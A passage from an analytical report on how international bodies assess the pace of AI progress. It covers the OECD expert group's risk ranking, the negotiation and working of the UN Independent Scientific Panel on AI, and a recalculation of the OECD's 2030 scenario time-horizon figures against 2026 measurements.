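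The meeting summaries may also understate the dispute. The group met again on the day the paper came out, and Daniel Faggella, a member who runs the research company Emerj, attended. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (DeMello, 2024), an account written for Emerj, describes a notable divide over AGI and a rare candid discussion of it. According to DeMello, most participants hesitated to make loss of human control a near-term focus. The OECD (2025) summary of the same meeting does not use the term AGI. DeMello's account relies on only one participant, but it is consistent with what members had said in June.

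### How much the ranking reveals

Members scored each risk's importance out of 10. As in the Pulse Check, their answers did not separate probability from severity, and the question did not let them give a date. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of causing 10 units of harm, and another has a 5% chance of causing 100. Both have an expected harm of five units, so a careful respondent would score them alike, although the first is ten times as likely. Similarly, a member who gives a risk 9 out of 10 may expect it in three years, or may expect it in thirty but fear it greatly.

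In September 2023, some members of the expert group pointed out that the survey had focused more on impact than on speed, although speed affects whether societies can respond. A technology that arrives gradually leaves more time to adapt, even if its eventual effect is the same. OECD staff replied that later forecasting work would deal with time horizons.

In November 2024, Yoshua Bengio and a colleague presented the group with the draft of what became the first International AI Safety Report. It found that experts disagree about some AI risks mainly because they expect capabilities to advance at different speeds. If that is right, much of the disagreement in the OECD scores probably came from beliefs about speed that nobody had asked members to state. A single question about when members expected certain capabilities would have let the OECD check.

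The group's membership could also have affected the ranking. The first meeting included staff from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which work on catastrophic risks. Staff from the AI Now Institute and Access Now, which concentrate more on corporate power and human rights, also attended. The views were mixed, but the organisers chose the proportions. In a group of 50, if ten members score a risk at 10 and the other forty give it an average of 5, the overall average is 6. Without those ten it would be 5, and on a list of closely spaced items one point could easily decide whether a risk reaches the top ten.

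The group's geographic makeup also limits the ranking. The attendance list of the first meeting includes no institution based in Africa, Latin America, China or India, although not all members necessarily attended. Some members raised this problem at the meeting, warning against the OECD writing standards that developing countries merely receive. The group might have ranked inequality higher if it had included more people from the countries likely to lose by it. The survey cannot show whether it would have, but the Pulse Check, which had many more respondents from outside the West, ranked inequality from concentrated control over AI third.

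People from the frontier AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended when the expert group met in July 2023. None of the four companies appears on the list for the September sessions, where members discussed the survey results, though their employees may still have answered the survey. Those employees have commercial reasons to promote or play down particular risks, but they also know more than most people about unreleased systems, which helps in judging how AI will develop.

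Some members suspected another bias, towards items people already understand. They argued that AI safety was easier to grasp than many of the other items, which might explain its higher scores. This concern applies to all expert surveys about the future. It gives some reason to doubt the order of the list but does not show which way the order is wrong, because a truly new danger would also tend to score low.

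The greatest loss of information came when the scores became an agreed list. An item averages 6 if every member scores it 6, but also if half score it 2 and half score it 10. A government should respond to the first case with moderate effort, and to the second by finding out which half is right, perhaps taking cheap precautions in the meantime. OECD staff had calculated the variance, which distinguishes the two cases, and in September 2023 members had asked to explore it further. One suggestion was the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a disputed topic until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. Another was to repeat the survey later and see whose opinions had changed. The paper's public summary lists ten risks but doesn't show which ones divided the group.

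Ministers can use an agreed list of ten priorities more easily than 131 scatter plots, and national delegates are more likely to accept a text that takes no position on AGI. Several of the recommended policies, such as liability rules and safety research, would be sensible at almost any pace of progress, so the lost detail matters little for them. It matters more when a government must decide how soon a measure has to be ready, because the lists contain no dates and the survey answers were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

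### From priorities to capabilities

The OECD tried to address the lack of timing estimates through a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind. Experts would give probabilities for future AI developments, and the OECD would compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI. This design is better suited than importance scores to assessing how fast AI could advance, because probabilities can later be checked against events. OECD staff described the exercise as experimental and planned to invite the group's members in July 2024.

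A separate survey covered thresholds, such as levels of risk or computing power, at which extra obligations begin. It drew 166 participants from the OECD's wider expert network, and 45 more answered a public consultation. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them. But they also reported a lack of reliable methods for estimating risks and assessing what models can do. The UN Advisory Body's undefined triggers for a stronger institution had the same weakness, and the OECD's experts had no ready solution.

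At the November 2024 meeting, participants again discussed how to handle disagreement. One expert proposed publishing the distribution of members' answers instead of relying on consensus. For future work, participants settled on two kinds of scenario, one about how AI might affect particular sectors and the other about which capabilities might emerge, if at all, and when. The second kind would focus on the speed of AI progress. The group has since held a seventh meeting, according to the OECD list, and its members commented on the OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030.

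## The mandate of the UN scientific panel

The UN panel began with less freedom than the OECD, whose staff and experts could decide for themselves to start asking when new AI capabilities might appear. Governments negotiated the panel's mandate for seven months in 2025, and during the talks they dropped an explicit instruction to assess AI capabilities and a plan for early warnings. The final text still allows the panel to write about the speed of AI progress, but the panel has to work mainly from what others have already published.

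### Recommendation 1 and the Global Digital Compact

The Advisory Body's members made a scientific panel the first of their seven recommendations. In the United Nations text of September 2024, recommendation 1 gave the panel three products:

- an annual report on AI-related "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties", which would also identify where scientists agreed on technology trends and where they needed more research;
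- quarterly digests of research on how AI could help to achieve the SDGs;
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and significant gaps in governance.

Both the annual and ad hoc reports would have helped governments follow how fast AI was advancing. A survey of capabilities repeated every year with the same measures shows the rate of improvement, and an ad hoc report can reach ministers between editions. The members also hoped to narrow the information gap between AI companies and the rest of the world, partly through companies sharing more of what they know.

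The Global Digital Compact, which heads of state adopted the same month, has one clause on the panel. *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a web page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reproduces the wording. Governments agreed to create a panel that would promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and draw on existing initiatives and research networks. The clause does not mention capabilities, technology trends or uncertainties, or provide for digests or ad hoc reports. This may be largely because the clause is short and governments still had to negotiate the details.

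### The drafts of 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. Their first summary of what governments wanted, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), reintroduced capabilities and wrongly listed "capability assessments" among the tasks in the Compact. The paper also proposed "horizon scanning" to assess the future directions of AI, early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and new research on gaps in countries' capacity. This was the clearest instruction on speed in the whole process, but it lasted less than three weeks.

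The first full draft, or zero draft, followed on 19 March. It still covered capabilities but replaced early warnings with "timely and adaptive outputs" on rapid advances, plus an annual report on research trends. The panel would have had a committee of 20 experts in charge of the work and a committee of 40 advisers to help them. In its comments, the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research and suggested that it collate information from bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes (ICC, 2025).

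By May, a single panel of 40 had replaced the two committees. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), an independent committee of 20 would have chosen the panel's members, and a "Plenary on AI" would have elected half of that committee. The UN General Assembly draft of June omitted the plenary, the appointment committee and the word "capabilities".

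| Text | What the panel should assess | Trends and new risks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 1, September 2024 | Capabilities, opportunities, risks, uncertainties | Agreement on technology trends; ad hoc reports on new risks |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Impacts, risks, opportunities | Nothing specific |
| Elements paper, February 2025 | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts, risks | Horizon scanning and early warnings |
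| Zero draft, March 2025 | Opportunities, risks, capabilities, impacts | Timely outputs on rapid advances; annual report on research trends |
| Second revision, June 2025 | Opportunities, risks, impacts | Thematic briefs, if the panel thinks them necessary |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Opportunities, risks, impacts | Thematic briefs, if the panel thinks them necessary |

The drafts do not record who asked for the cuts. The business federation wanted no new research, and under the June wording the panel would similarly synthesise and analyse "existing research". But the federation had kept "capabilities" in its own proposed text, so its comments do not explain why that word was removed.

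This may be partly because governments could not agree on how the panel should work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts, while the global North opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not settle on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution.

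Some of the later changes made the panel stronger. In June the negotiators had only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third revision required them to. It also let the panel set up working groups and consult outside experts.

On 17 July the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out a fourth revision of the UN General Assembly draft under a silence procedure, which meant the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by the next day. The revision no longer included a limit of two members per nationality or "due consideration" for governments' nominations. Both provisions were back in the text that the Assembly adopted in August, so at least one government had presumably objected.

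### The final terms

Under resolution 79/325, the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates for the General Assembly to appoint. The criteria are expertise in AI or related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.

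Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the UN General Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it set no rule for when a member should step aside.

The panel must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The UN supports the panel from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end.

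Governments still disagree about what they want from a non-prescriptive body. At the first such update, on 19 June 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries, and asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India and Switzerland wanted the panel to stay out of policy. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it, according to a machine-made record, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel can therefore report that AI is accelerating but cannot advise governments to prepare a particular law or institution in response.

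### The appointment of members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The 40 people on the Secretary-General's list, 19 women and 21 men, came from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States had two each.

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not record a position.

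The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection applies better to what might come after it. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing possible conflicts of interest from links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN account includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

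The US vote did not keep Americans off the panel, but it may leave the panel with less information from US companies, which develop many of the leading models. A sympathetic US government could have encouraged those companies to share information.

### Whether the panel may forecast

The resolution neither forbids nor calls for forecasts. The best argument that the panel may make them rests on the word "risks", because assessing a risk requires some view of the future. The phrase "existing research" also leaves room for forecasts, because published research includes forecasts, expert surveys and trend lines that the panel can compare and criticise. A simple projection from published data would probably count as analysis. A new survey like the Pulse Check, or a forecasting exercise like the one the OECD planned with Hypermind, would be harder to justify.

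The UN describes the panel's role more broadly than the resolution does. On its FAQ page, it calls the panel an "early-warning and foresight mechanism" and lists AI capabilities among its subjects, although governments had removed both ideas from the drafts. The panel's members have also taken a broad view, and one of their seven working groups covers the science of AI and where it may be heading. In June, Bengio told governments that they were collectively overlooking the range of directions the technology could take, since progress might stop or continue at its current rate.

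Dropping the word "capabilities" has therefore made little difference so far, though it could matter in a dispute. At the June briefing, India called for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate". A government that disliked a forecast could argue that the panel's mandate did not call for it, and could raise the objection again when the Assembly reviews the panel in 2027.

The thematic briefs are the closest remaining equivalent to the ad hoc reports in recommendation 1. The panel treats them as separate publications that it can issue at any time, although the resolution's phrase "summary report including thematic briefs" could mean chapters of the annual report. Separate briefs would be well suited to reporting on a sudden change in the pace of AI. However, co-chair Maria Ressa listed different subjects in June: the environment, child safety, governance instruments and sectors such as space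 and finance. Her list did not include recent developments in AI, which the European Union had suggested as the subject of a brief.

### Company data and unreleased models

Governments gave the panel no right to inspect a model, question a company or demand its records. They also made no arrangement for handling trade secrets. Members may consult company staff informally, and companies may volunteer information, but companies can refuse without giving a reason.

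A body that works from publications will tend to learn about the most advanced systems late, which seriously limits any judgement it makes about the speed of progress. Developers know how their newest systems perform before anyone else does, and outside researchers then need months or years to test a system and publish the results. Such a body may not see some of the most capable systems at all, because leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, according to the United Nations panel's preliminary report.

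Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. These members may know things they can't use in the panel's work, because their employers presumably expect them to keep secrets and nobody else could check a finding that relied on their private knowledge.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though the panel itself warns that many safety assessments come from developers. The criticism is fair, though a panel without access to the systems cannot simply produce better evidence. It could explain how it accounts for the source of each result, as the critics ask, and its mandate already permits this.

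### The military exclusion

The limit to non-military matters became stricter with each draft. The June draft mentioned it only when describing the Compact. The third revision applied it to the resolution itself, and from July it also covered the panel's activities. Military use of AI is therefore outside the panel's remit, although Pulse Check respondents had ranked it second among 14 possible harms.

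The exclusion probably removes little of the evidence on how capable general-purpose models are, since armies and civilians can use the same ones. It removes more of the evidence on why these models are advancing, because military budgets and rivalry between states may push developers to move faster, and the panel cannot examine either in a military setting. The panel also cannot assess systems that armed forces develop in secret, though it would have had little chance of seeing them anyway.

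The boundary between military and non-military uses is least clear in cybersecurity, where the same skill at finding software flaws can serve a company, a criminal or an army. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had left out military applications but covered attacks by criminals and terrorists. Russia's representative insisted at the same meeting that the panel should consider only non-military uses, so this reading of the mandate may be challenged.

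### How forty people agree

The resolution has no voting rule, no definition of consensus and no provision for dissent. On the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. In June 2026 the UK was still asking whether the panel would publish its methodology.

Earlier in the same June briefing, Bengio had described a sign-off procedure that the members had created. Once the report was written, each member could read all of it and accept or reject it, with any rejection noted at the end. Nobody rejected the text. The procedure prevents any one member from vetoing the majority's view, but it is less useful to a member who accepts nearly all of the report and thinks one estimate of the pace of progress is badly wrong, because rejecting a whole report over one sentence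 is a drastic step.

Ressa told governments that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and described the report they would receive as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her remarks suggest that some members would have accepted a more alarming text. But she was speaking for a group, and members who found the report too gloomy may also have compromised.

The panel's preliminary report describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". That phrase is not in the resolution, but the aim is sensible, and Tucker and colleagues judge the report by it. They argue that the report smooths over disagreements it should have shown, and they want it to set out competing positions and state how confident the panel's members are in each. This would be especially useful on the question of how fast AI will advance, because agreed wording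 does not show how many members expect acceleration.

### The climate panel as a model

The Advisory Body's members named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent. Like the UN panel, the IPCC assesses published research and avoids telling governments what to do. The main difference is the role of governments, which help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. A plenary of all the IPCC's member states also sets its rules of procedure. The UN panel's members choose their own topics and methods, and their findings don't need approval from governments or UN officials.

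Governments can't easily disown a summary they have all approved line by line, but the approval process is slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the slower end of the UN panel's range, it grows more than a thousandfold in six years, and a report that took that long would describe systems no longer in use. Even an annual report is soon out of date, because the horizon grows three to eight times in a year if it doubles every four to seven months.

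The UN panel's faster timetable leaves less time for scrutiny than the IPCC's long cycles, which allow extensive review of drafts. The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, and Ressa said they had roughly a month to debate the contents.

Independence from governments is also an advantage on a subject as uncertain as the pace of AI. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Governments that want to protect their own AI industries, or catch up with those of other countries, would have similar reasons to bargain over a forecast.

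### The Carnegie proposal for two reports

A month before governments adopted the Compact, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single body could do this job. The paper drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held with the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It described a conflict between the qualities that governments wanted. Including every country and topic builds political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the work rigorous but excludes the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves.

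They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one through a broad process modelled on the IPCC, with governments closely involved. A separate body of independent scientists would produce the other, an annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. They suggested the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council as possible hosts for the second report, though none was ideal.

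| | Proposed UN process | Proposed separate assessment | UN panel as created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Scientists and governments together | Independent scientists | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
| Subject | A broad range of AI issues | Risks from advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Frequency | A cycle of several years | Every year | Every year, plus optional briefs |

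Governments combined the broad subject of the first report with the scientific independence and annual timetable of the second. The Carnegie paper had warned against a similar arrangement, a purely scientist-led process at the UN, because it might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win the political support that comes from involving governments.

The first half of that warning has not come true so far. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report does the opposite, putting frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause. The second half looks better supported. Although 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, no government has had to accept the findings, and the country with the most computing power for AI rejects the panel's role.

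The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment of advanced AI, continued after the UN panel began work. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the two efforts share advisers and experts, but warned that too close a link could slow the independent report or compromise it. The link is very close, since Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The panel thus gets some of the technical depth that its own mandate does not provide for, but resolution 79/325 does not guarantee continued access to that work or include a replacement if the Safety Report ends.

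## The OECD's four scenarios for AI progress to 2030

The OECD did not need a negotiated mandate to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues published their paper on 3 February 2026. It describes four scenarios for planning, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judge all four plausible but do not predict that any will happen or give odds. Some of their numbers are nevertheless precise enough to compare with what happened in 2026.

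### How the OECD team worked

Hobbs and colleagues based the scenarios mainly on a review of research on AI trends and interviews with experts. They also used standard foresight techniques, such as mapping the forces that drive a technology, and extended existing trend lines to mid-2030 to make the scenarios more concrete. Their evidence on AI capabilities ends in October 2025.

They name their nine experts, unlike the OECD staff who summarised the expert group's meetings. Stuart Russell works in the United States, Yoshua Bengio in Canada, Álvaro Soto in Chile, Hiroshi Ishiguro in Japan, Friedrik Heintz in Sweden, Susan Leavy in Ireland, and Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings and Jonas Sandbrink in the United Kingdom. Eight represent universities, and Sandbrink represents the AI Security Institute, a government body. None represents a company that builds frontier AI, so the interviews probably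 added little inside knowledge of unreleased systems. None works in Africa, China or India.

The team asked what peak performance AI systems would reliably achieve by 2030, what would still be out of reach, and when, if ever, systems with little or no human input would exceed people on most relevant abilities. These questions were much better suited to judging the speed of progress than the expert group's 2023 importance scores. But the published answers are only summaries, without individual dates or counts, so "some experts" could mean two of the nine or six.

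When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described performance levels that matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included human-level AI or superintelligence in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. They expected the fastest gains in mathematics, programming and other well-defined problems with good data, and thought robotics, creativity, long-range planning and open-ended social tasks would probably improve more slowly. The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios.

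### Why the range stayed so wide

Much of the evidence concerns the inputs to AI, which are easier to project than its abilities. Since 2010, developers have more than quadrupled the computing power used in frontier training runs every year, a rate that multiplies it by 10,000 in under seven years. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run 10,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is feasible by 2030. Such a run could need about 6 gigawatts of power, nearly a third of what all US data centres were using when researchers made the estimate.

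Developers have also learned to do more with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Five more years at that pace would reduce it about 180-fold. However, developers may already have made the easiest improvements, and some methods seem to help only in very large models, so progress in algorithms may depend on continued growth in computing power.

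It was less clear that more computing power would keep producing more useful systems. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost fifteen times as much per unit of text produced as the older GPT-4o. It scored higher on a range of benchmarks, but users in a public ranking did not prefer it. Some experts the team consulted noted that a large share of users might not notice gains in competition mathematics or difficult programming.

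A newer method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, rewards a model for working step by step towards correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer. The OECD team therefore expected the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics, but did not know how far the gains would carry over to work that is harder to check. Computing power for this training was growing about tenfold a year, and the team expected that growth to slow to fourfold in 2026 as the training used up the available supply.

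Other weaknesses could slow AI progress even if these methods kept working. AI systems learned very little from use after their release, lost track of long tasks and handled unfamiliar physical settings badly. The scenarios differ mainly in how many of these problems developers solve. In "accelerates", AI systems also help to develop their successors. Trials of the coding assistants available in 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether AI can do this.

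### The Capability Indicators and the scores

The team described all four scenarios in the same terms, using the OECD's Capability Indicators. These are nine scales that compare AI with human abilities on five levels, where level 5 is roughly human level. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed them, and the OECD published a beta version in mid-2025. Each scale combines several dimensions. The one for physical manipulation, for example, covers the range of movement, the objects, the environment and time pressure.

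The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical and show the highest level AI systems might reach in each scenario.

| Indicator | What it covers | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
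| Problem solving | Multi-step reasoning, prediction, explanation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | New, valuable and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting varied and complex scenes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
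| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These scales cover much more of human ability than a software test, which is a strength in a document for education and labour ministries. They are also very coarse, so a system could improve for years without moving up a level. Social interaction, for example, scores 3 in both "slows" and "continues", although AI manages simple exchanges with several people in "slows" and keeps up lasting relationships with many in "continues".

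The starting point is also out of date. The scores describe AI capabilities in late 2024, but the team's other evidence runs to October 2025, and in between, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A scenario in which progress stalls at the 2025 level should start from what systems could do in 2025, which the table doesn't show.

### Four futures and their variants

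In "stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They do tasks that would take a person hours, but still invent facts and need detailed instructions and checking. Companies keep finding new uses for them, so the effects on the economy can grow even though the technology does not improve. A technical limit, a collapse in investment or a change of policy might cause the stall. One difficulty with this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues note, is that even disappointing returns would probably bring some improvement.

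In the "Slows" scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It reasons at the level of a researcher in structured fields such as mathematics and science, and completes well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. People still divide up the work, supply the context and review important decisions. Robots mostly remain in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses.

In the "continues" scenario, AI changes as much in the five years to 2030 as it did in the previous five. It carries out many entirely digital professional tasks that would take a person about a month. People set the direction and limits. The systems still can't learn continuously as people do, but regular retraining and large stores of notes partly make up for this. Some robots can work outside factories.

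In the "Accelerates" scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work by 2030. It pursues broad goals and revises them when circumstances change. Robots lag behind people in most roles unless developers design them for a particular one.

The team gives each scenario a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discoveries slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy ones. Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years, held for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new techniques replaced old ones.

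These examples show that technologies can follow any of the four paths, but they don't help predict which one AI will take, because the team chose each example to fit its scenario. The aircraft comparison is the weakest because engineers could explain why flying faster was impractical for passengers, but nobody has identified a comparable barrier for AI.

Each scenario also has two variants, in which some abilities advance faster or slower than others. For example, AI might become excellent at solving problems in narrow fields while general progress stalls, or it might keep advancing but have a poor memory. The two variants of the "accelerates" scenario are AGI and superintelligence. The AGI variant requires level 5 on all nine scales, including the two for robots. In the superintelligence variant, AI matches humans on the two robot scales and exceeds them on the other seven.

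This definition of AGI is demanding. Many others require only cognitive work, and under those the main "accelerates" scenario already describes AGI in 2030. The OECD paper also gave governments a much fuller account of what very fast progress might mean than the UN Advisory Body's 2024 report had.

### The arithmetic behind the hours

The scenarios also contain projections of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes half the time. For software, the OECD team started from GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, and a doubling time of seven months. They then varied what happens to the doubling time:

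- in "stalls", the horizon doubles once more and stops;
- in "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before;
- in "continues", every doubling takes seven months;
- in "accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Let d be the length of the first doubling in months, here seven, and n the number of doublings. If the pace holds, n doublings take nd months. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, they take d + 1.3d + 1.3²d + … + 1.3ⁿ⁻¹d = d(1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 months. If each is 10% shorter than the one before, they take d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

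October 2025 to mid-2030 is about 57 months. For "slows", setting the total time for n doublings equal to 57 months gives 1.3ⁿ = 1 + 0.3 × 57/7 = 3.44, so n is about 4.7. A two-hour horizon then grows to 2 × 2^4.7, or roughly 52 hours. The same steps give the other results.

| Scenario | Doublings in 57 months | Horizon from a 2-hour start | In working time | Figure in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
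| Stalls | 1 | 4 hours | Half a day | 4 hours |
| Slows | 4.7 | 52 hours | Just over a week | 2 days |
| Continues | 8.1 | 565 hours | 14 weeks | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 16.0 | About 130,000 hours | About 65 years | More than 1 month |

The working times assume a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year. The OECD's own starting point was slightly higher than two hours, but its paper gives two figures for it, 137 minutes in an annex table and 217 in the text beside it. The table is right, because the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's result for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes, which someone presumably copied as 217.

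Starting from 137 minutes, eight doublings in 56 months give 35,072 minutes, or 585 hours. That equals the published figure of 24 days only if a "day" means 24 hours of work. The 2 days in the "slows" scenario are likewise about 58 hours. The annex confirms this, since the team stopped its projections at 43,830 minutes and called that roughly a month, which is correct only if work continues around the clock.

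The printed figures are easy to misread because they count 24-hour days rather than working days. A manager who sees "24 days" will think of about 190 hours of work, but the projection is three times as long. It is also much longer than the "roughly a month" tasks in the scenario's description. The entry for science questions is inconsistent, because the paper gives more than a month in "slows" but exactly one month in "continues", where progress is faster. A "greater than" sign is probably missing.

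The label "more than 1 month" understates the difference between the "accelerates" and "continues" scenarios. With the OECD's exact inputs, the "accelerates" horizon reaches about 90,000 hours in 56 months, roughly 150 times the figure for "continues". One month later it is close to 150,000 hours. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit within d/0.1 = 70 months, so the formula, taken literally, makes AI's horizon infinite by August 2031.

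No real technology can do that. A task of 90,000 hours is 45 years of one person's work, and nobody could test an AI system on it. Hobbs and colleagues had a good reason to stop at a month, since they doubted that the time horizon is a useful measure beyond that length, but they could have printed the result with a warning. Without one, readers can't see that the numerical version of "accelerates" grows explosively and has little to do with the careful description beside it.

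The team admits that the 10% is "relatively arbitrary", and nobody has measured the actual percentage. Changing it moves the scenario's arrival by up to a decade. In the team's calculations, the scenario arrives in 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster, in 2034 if each is 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doubling time never changes. These dates would fit a definition of arrival as about twenty doublings, a millionfold increase.

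The projections cover seven kinds of task, of which software has the best data. For using a computer by sight, the 2030 horizon is 3 minutes if progress stalls, 3 hours if it slows and more than a month if it continues. These results deserve less trust than those for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian studied METR's software tasks, but if the same holds elsewhere, computer use began in the range where doubling the horizon is easier.

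### The time horizon in 2026

The formulas imply that in November 2026, thirteen months after October 2025, the horizon should have been about 4.6 hours in "stalls", 7.4 in "slows", 8.3 in "continues" and 8.8 in "accelerates". The last three are too close together for any measurement to have told them apart.

The actual figure was far above the values in all four OECD scenarios. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week means 40 hours, that is more than four times the "accelerates" value. On the OECD's accelerating path, the horizon would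 not have reached 40 hours until late 2027.

The "Stalls" scenario failed even sooner. By January 2026, before the scenarios came out, METR had measured a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, slightly above the level at which progress was supposed to stop. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had reached about 12 hours. Progress may still stall from here, and Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance until 2027 and then level off, but a plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible.

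The exact horizons are uncertain. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had only estimates of how long they would take people. METR has since added longer tasks, so the figures from 2025 and late 2026 are based on different sets of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, which matters more here, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that shifts all the horizons together doesn't affect the growth between them.

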